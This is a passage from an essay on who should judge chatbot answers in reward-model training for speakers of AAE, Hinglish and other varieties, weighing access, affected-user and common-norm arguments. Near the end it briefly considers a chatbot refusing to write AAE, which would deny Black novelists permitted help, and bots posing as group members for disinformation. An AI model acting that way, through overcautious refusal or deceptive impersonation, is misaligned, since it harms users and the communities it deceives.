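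Baker-Bell (2020), in *What's Anti-Blackness Got to Do Wit It?*, argues that telling Black students to switch to standard English to avoid discrimination penalises them for other people's racism. In a talk reported by the University at Buffalo (2021), Baker-Bell said that speaking standard English does not overcome institutional racism or protect unarmed Black people from police shootings.

Experiments support both sides. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago about 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with names typical of white Americans got replies about 10% of the time, and those with names typical of Black Americans about 6.5%. Both groups of résumés used equally standard English, so good English hadn't removed the prejudice.

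In a 1999 study, the linguist John Baugh telephoned landlords around San Francisco and said the same sentence in different accents. In Woodside, a mostly white town, he got appointments after about 70% of his calls in a standard accent and 29% in an African American one. The standard accent helped him, but probably because landlords took him for white, an advantage that might have disappeared when they met him.

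Delpit and her critics are therefore partly answering different questions. Delpit asks what helps a particular student now, while Flores and Rosa ask what would end the ranking. Flores and Rosa say explicitly that they aren't telling anyone to avoid the standard. A letter in the standard language can help a tenant get a viewing even if it doesn't change the landlord's prejudice.

Flores and Rosa want teachers to focus less on changing how people speak and more on how listeners hear them. A reward model is a kind of listener, and a developer can retrain it, though not human listeners such as landlords.

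Delpit's own work gives reason to doubt that a chatbot gives learners what they need simply by writing standard English. She compared two reading programmes. One covered the names and sounds of two letters, how to write them and how to blend them into "me" in a single lesson. The other took about forty lessons. Delpit thought the slow programme was too slow, but it taught children something new, while the fast one mostly let children who already knew the material show that they did. A chatbot that answers an AAE speaker in standard English without explaining the rules is more like the fast programme. Annotators following Delpit would have to reward an explanation of a rule when the user wants to learn it. She also wanted teachers to explain that the rules are arbitrary and to consult adults who share the children's culture, so her argument doesn't support leaving the decision to outside experts.

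Defenders of the access argument also sometimes take it too far. If a user needs standard English for a job application, the chatbot must be able to write it well. But that doesn't justify marking down a good answer about a phone battery because it is in African American English.

### The people affected should judge

The affected-user argument starts from consequences:

1. The people who live with an answer have the best claim to judge it.
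2. Those people are the users.
3. What users choose shows what is good for them.

The first premise seems to fail when users can't judge. A patient has more at stake in a drug dose than anyone else, but may not notice when the dose is wrong. The natural reply is that patients can still judge whether they understood the answer and whether it dealt with their question. The premise then holds only for what users know enough to judge, since having a claim to judge doesn't give them that knowledge.

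A chatbot's writing also affects people other than the user. A landlord reads the letter it drafted for a tenant, and a novelist may use it to write dialogue that caricatures speakers of a dialect. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls for limits on what users can get a system to do to other people. Such limits would still let users have most of the say over answers that only they will read.

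A deeper problem with the premise that choices show what is good for people is that preferences can adapt to circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster explained adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides he doesn't want them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Elster thought of this as an unconscious process that spares people the discomfort of wanting what they can't have. Other philosophers also count preferences that come from lifelong habit as adaptive. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in India who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. Ann Cudd writes of "deformed desires", in which oppressed people come to want what oppresses them.

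If AAE speakers prefer standard answers because schools taught them to despise AAE, their votes may be of this kind. *Dismantling anti-black linguistic racism in English language arts classrooms* (Baker-Bell, 2020) describes a ninth-grade class of Black girls in Detroit, all AAE speakers, who read one passage in AAE and one in standard English and drew the speakers they imagined. They associated standard English with "smart" and "good", and AAE with "thug", "ghetto" and bad grades.

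The girls' descriptions suggest shame, but the two passages differed in content. Only the AAE speaker threatened to drop a teacher's class and mentioned a boy calling that teacher "a dime piece" (a very attractive woman). The standard speaker had "a rich conversation" about the war. Some of the girls may have been judging what the speakers talked about.

A preference for standard English can also be strategic. In another study that Baker-Bell describes, a boy said that to get a good job he would have to "learn to talk White". He might have been right about employers, and unlike the fox, who stopped wanting the grapes, he still wanted the job.

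Some philosophers warn against dismissing the choices of oppressed people. Uma Narayan objects to treating women who accept restrictive customs as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* reports that Serene Khader wants such people treated as agents who choose reasonably among limited options. An AAE speaker who prefers standard English for medical advice may be making such a choice.

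Writers on AI raise the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns that a system that follows preferences could act on data that reflects "entrenched discrimination". Representing more groups doesn't remove the danger, because each group can have its own prejudices. According to *Position* (2026), a system that faithfully reproduces every group's views only "gives bias a menu". *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through using a system, so their satisfaction with it can't show whether it respected their wishes or shaped them. If chatbots have never answered AAE speakers in good AAE, those speakers may reasonably doubt that a chatbot could.

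None of this helps the case for experts, because teachers and editors learned their preferences in the same schools. It also doesn't justify reversing the speakers' votes. If a developer decided that the 70% of AAE speakers who chose the standard chatbot didn't really prefer it, the developer would be one more outsider correcting them. Adaptive preferences arise because people lack an option, so it makes more sense to offer speakers a good answer in AAE and see whether their choices change.

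### A system for everyone needs one norm

People who make the common-medium argument say that a chatbot serves a whole country or most of the world, that people who share a system need a shared norm, and that the standard variety is the norm most of them have learned. They conclude that the people who know the standard best should judge the chatbot's language. The central claim appears in Spiked's *No, it’s not racist to teach kids to speak properly* (2022), which concedes that standards are "somewhat arbitrary" but holds that a standard way of communicating has the best chance of being clear to most people, most of the time.

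But unlike a newspaper, which prints one text for all its readers, a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user and can use a different variety of the language each time. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that AI can support many varieties through translation and dialect-sensitive conversation, without requiring everyone to adopt one norm.

Defenders of a common default can reply that people forward a chatbot's answers, compare them with friends and show them to doctors. A developer also has to check that safety rules work in every variety the chatbot writes, which is much easier for one variety than for fifty. These are good reasons for a common default, but the chatbot could still use another variety when a user asks for it.

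Whether the standard is the best candidate also depends on who needs to communicate. London or New York norms may suit some readers and not others, as in Quirk's argument with Kachru. Smith and colleagues point out that national AI projects can reduce the dominance of American English but still favour one national standard over regional and indigenous varieties.

Even if everyone needs one norm, prescriptive experts may not be its best judges. If the aim is for as many people as possible to understand an answer, the obvious test is to give it to speakers of many varieties and see what they understand. An editor would then be useful for repairing the sentences they didn't understand.

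### A pupil, a patient and a novelist

Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot to correct an essay that includes the sentence "They was talking when she was at the board." The access argument is strongest here, since the pupil has asked for standard English and a teacher will mark the result. An experienced teacher should be a good judge of whether the chatbot changed "They was" to "They were" and left "she was" alone. Under Delpit's version of the argument, a correction that explains the rule would also be better than one that only rewrites the text.

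The pupil is the person affected, but may prefer whichever version seems likely to get the best mark on this essay, even if it teaches them nothing. The common-medium argument matters here only because examiners who have never met the pupil must be able to read the essay. If the pupil had asked only for a spelling check, the teacher's knowledge of grammar would be no reason to reward a rewrite.

A patient in Delhi writes, "Kal se double dose, theek hai?" The Hindi word "kal" can mean "yesterday" or "tomorrow", and the message has no verb to show which, so the patient may have been taking a double dose since yesterday or may plan to start tomorrow. A pharmacist who doesn't speak Hindi can judge whether a double dose is safe but would miss the ambiguity, while a Hinglish speaker would notice it but may not know the safe dose. The best reply would probably be to ask which day the patient means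 and which medicine it is, and warn against exceeding the prescribed dose in the meantime.

The competence argument therefore supports having the pharmacist judge the dose and Hinglish speakers judge the message. It gives no special role to an editor who wants pure Hindi or pure English. The access argument is irrelevant here because nobody will mark the patient's grammar. The common-medium argument has some force for units and drug names, which should match the packet whatever language the rest of the message uses.

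If a novelist asks for dialogue between two sisters in AAE, an answer in standard English would fail. AAE speakers are the best judges of whether the sisters' lines sound natural, but an experienced fiction editor may be better at judging whether the scene works. The common-medium argument also applies, though less strongly, if the novelist wants readers elsewhere to follow the dialogue.

Speakers may still reject authentic dialogue because they dislike seeing it in print. Baker-Bell recounts how the poet June Jordan taught Alice Walker's *The Color Purple* to a class of Black undergraduates. Nearly all of them criticised the language of its narrator, Celie, though Jordan thought they talked much as she did. Baker-Bell attributes this to shame, but the students may also have disliked the dialect spelling or a rural voice from decades earlier. If they had been annotators asked which passage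 they preferred, they might have taught a reward model to avoid the kind of language that Walker used so well. A developer would do better to ask annotators whether the character would say the line.

### Dividing the question

In all three cases, different people are good at judging different parts of an answer, which suggests dividing the judging among them. Specialists would judge the facts, and speakers of the variety would judge clarity and authenticity. The user's request would set the register and, if the user names one, the variety.

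| Request | Specialists judge | Speakers judge | The request sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an essay | Whether the corrections follow the standard | Whether the pupil's meaning survived | Standard, formal |
| Check a drug dose | Whether the advice is safe | Whether the chatbot understood "kal" and the reply is clear | Nothing explicit |
| Write dialogue | Whether the scene works | Whether the sisters would say it | AAE, informal |

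Prescriptive experts have a definite role in the first row. When a user asks for the standard variety, the task depends on facts about its rules, and a teacher is the specialist in those rules. Under this scheme, the teacher has no such authority over the other two answers.

Dividing the work between a pharmacist and everyday speakers would cost more than collecting a single overall judgement. At invented prices, one annotator who spends five minutes on a pair at $36 an hour would cost $3. A pharmacist who spends five minutes at $60 an hour and three speakers who spend three minutes each at $30 an hour would together cost $9.50. For 10,000 pairs, the bill would rise from $30,000 to $95,000, or to $55,000 if the facts differed in only a fifth of the pairs and the pharmacist skipped the rest. These figures leave out the cost of finding speakers of each variety. For widely spoken varieties such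 as Hinglish, a developer could save money by hiring pharmacists who speak them.

It is also hard to decide who counts as a speaker. A developer could ask people whether they grew up with the variety and still use it, and a few comprehension questions, such as what "She been married" means, would catch some false claims. But a strict test may exclude people who speak the variety. Speakers on a panel can also be as prescriptive as editors. Flores and Rosa note that people often scold US Latinos for saying "parqueando" for "parking" instead of "estacionando". A panel of Spanish speakers from Madrid might well do the same, even though the user says "parqueando". Minority varieties have internal rankings too. Smith and colleagues cite research on speakers of Nahuatl, an indigenous language of Mexico. Spanish speakers look down on them as rural, and they similarly divide themselves into more urban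 and more rural groups.

The parts of the judgement will sometimes conflict. A pharmacist may prefer a long answer with every warning, while speakers find a short one clearer. The developer could give the pharmacist a veto on safety and use the speakers' judgement of clarity only to choose between answers the pharmacist accepts. A specialist's veto is sensible for drug doses but would make little sense for fictional dialogue. The user's request can also conflict with the speakers' judgement, as when a novelist wants a comic exaggeration that speakers find insulting.

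Somebody has to rank the criteria for each kind of request, so the division gives the developer the discretion that Buyl and colleagues say annotators now have. This is an improvement if the developer publishes the ranking. Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who also weigh conflicting principles but whose decisions higher courts can review. A written rule that safety comes before clarity would give critics something to review, which a single vote for answer A does not.

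Sometimes a request doesn't make clear which register or variety the reply should use. The patient wrote in Hinglish but didn't ask for a reply in Hinglish, and the AAE speaker with the failing battery didn't ask for any variety. A developer still needs a default, and choosing one means relying on speakers' stated preferences, which stigma may have shaped.

Developers and researchers have tried parts of the scheme. Machine translation researchers have long scored accuracy separately from fluency. In 2022, DeepMind trained its chatbot Sparrow partly on raters' judgements of whether an answer broke a particular rule. Buyl and colleagues also compare answers on one principle at a time. These projects make it credible that judges can assess one quality at a time. But none of them has specialists judge facts and everyday speakers judge clarity while the request sets the register, so they don't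 show that the full scheme would produce a better chatbot.

### Who controls the language

Under this division, the developer still hires the speakers, writes their questions and owns the result. Smith and colleagues think this control is the main problem. They argue that no single way of handling language varieties is correct, and that a few companies decide for everyone. They want communities to be equal partners in developing large models, with the power to decide how developers use their language data. They also want funders to help communities build their own datasets and models.

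Their clearest example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori-owned non-profit in New Zealand. In 2018 it held a competition in which Māori speakers recorded more than 300 hours of annotated speech. It used the recordings to build speech recognition and pronunciation tools, and set its own rules for protecting the data. Masakhane, a network of more than a thousand people in 30 African countries, has produced translation results for about 40 African languages.

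Iceland's arrangement with OpenAI is weaker. The government worked with the company, and 40 volunteers helped train GPT-4 on Icelandic grammar and culture. Smith and colleagues say OpenAI benefits from this work, but it is unclear how much of the money reaches Icelandic speakers. The volunteers could improve the model's Icelandic without controlling how OpenAI used it.

Better labels from speakers can also make a chatbot more useful to people who want to exploit a variety. Smith and colleagues worry about appropriation, in which outsiders profit from a community's language while its speakers still suffer for using it. They mention a "Gen Z Translator" for ChatGPT that often produces AAE and presents it as young people's slang. Baker-Bell makes the same complaint about advertising, citing examples such as "cray cray" on Snickers wrappers. She points out that schools still treat AAE as a sign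 of low intelligence when Black children use it.

The other worry is surveillance and deception. A bot that writes convincing AAE could enter a private group and pass as a member, and Smith and colleagues cite Russian disinformation accounts that posed as Black people. An AAE speaker who marks down unnatural phrases would help make such accounts more convincing. But a chatbot that refuses to write AAE would also refuse Black novelists, and Smith and colleagues regard such suppression as a harm too. The risk is greater for a tool that produces thousands of posts than for one that helps with a scene, so limiting mass posting may protect a community better than banning chatbots from writing its dialect.

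Community control also requires somebody who can speak for the community. Te Hiku Media has an established role in preserving one language, but no organisation has a comparable claim to represent all AAE speakers. In the mid-1990s the school board in Oakland, California, declared AAE, which it called Ebonics, a distinct language that teachers should respect while teaching standard English. Many people wrongly thought the schools would teach Ebonics, and Flores and Rosa report that many African Americans considered the resolution misguided at best. If a company had asked the board how its chatbot should write, the board would have given a clear answer, but many AAE speakers would have disagreed with it.
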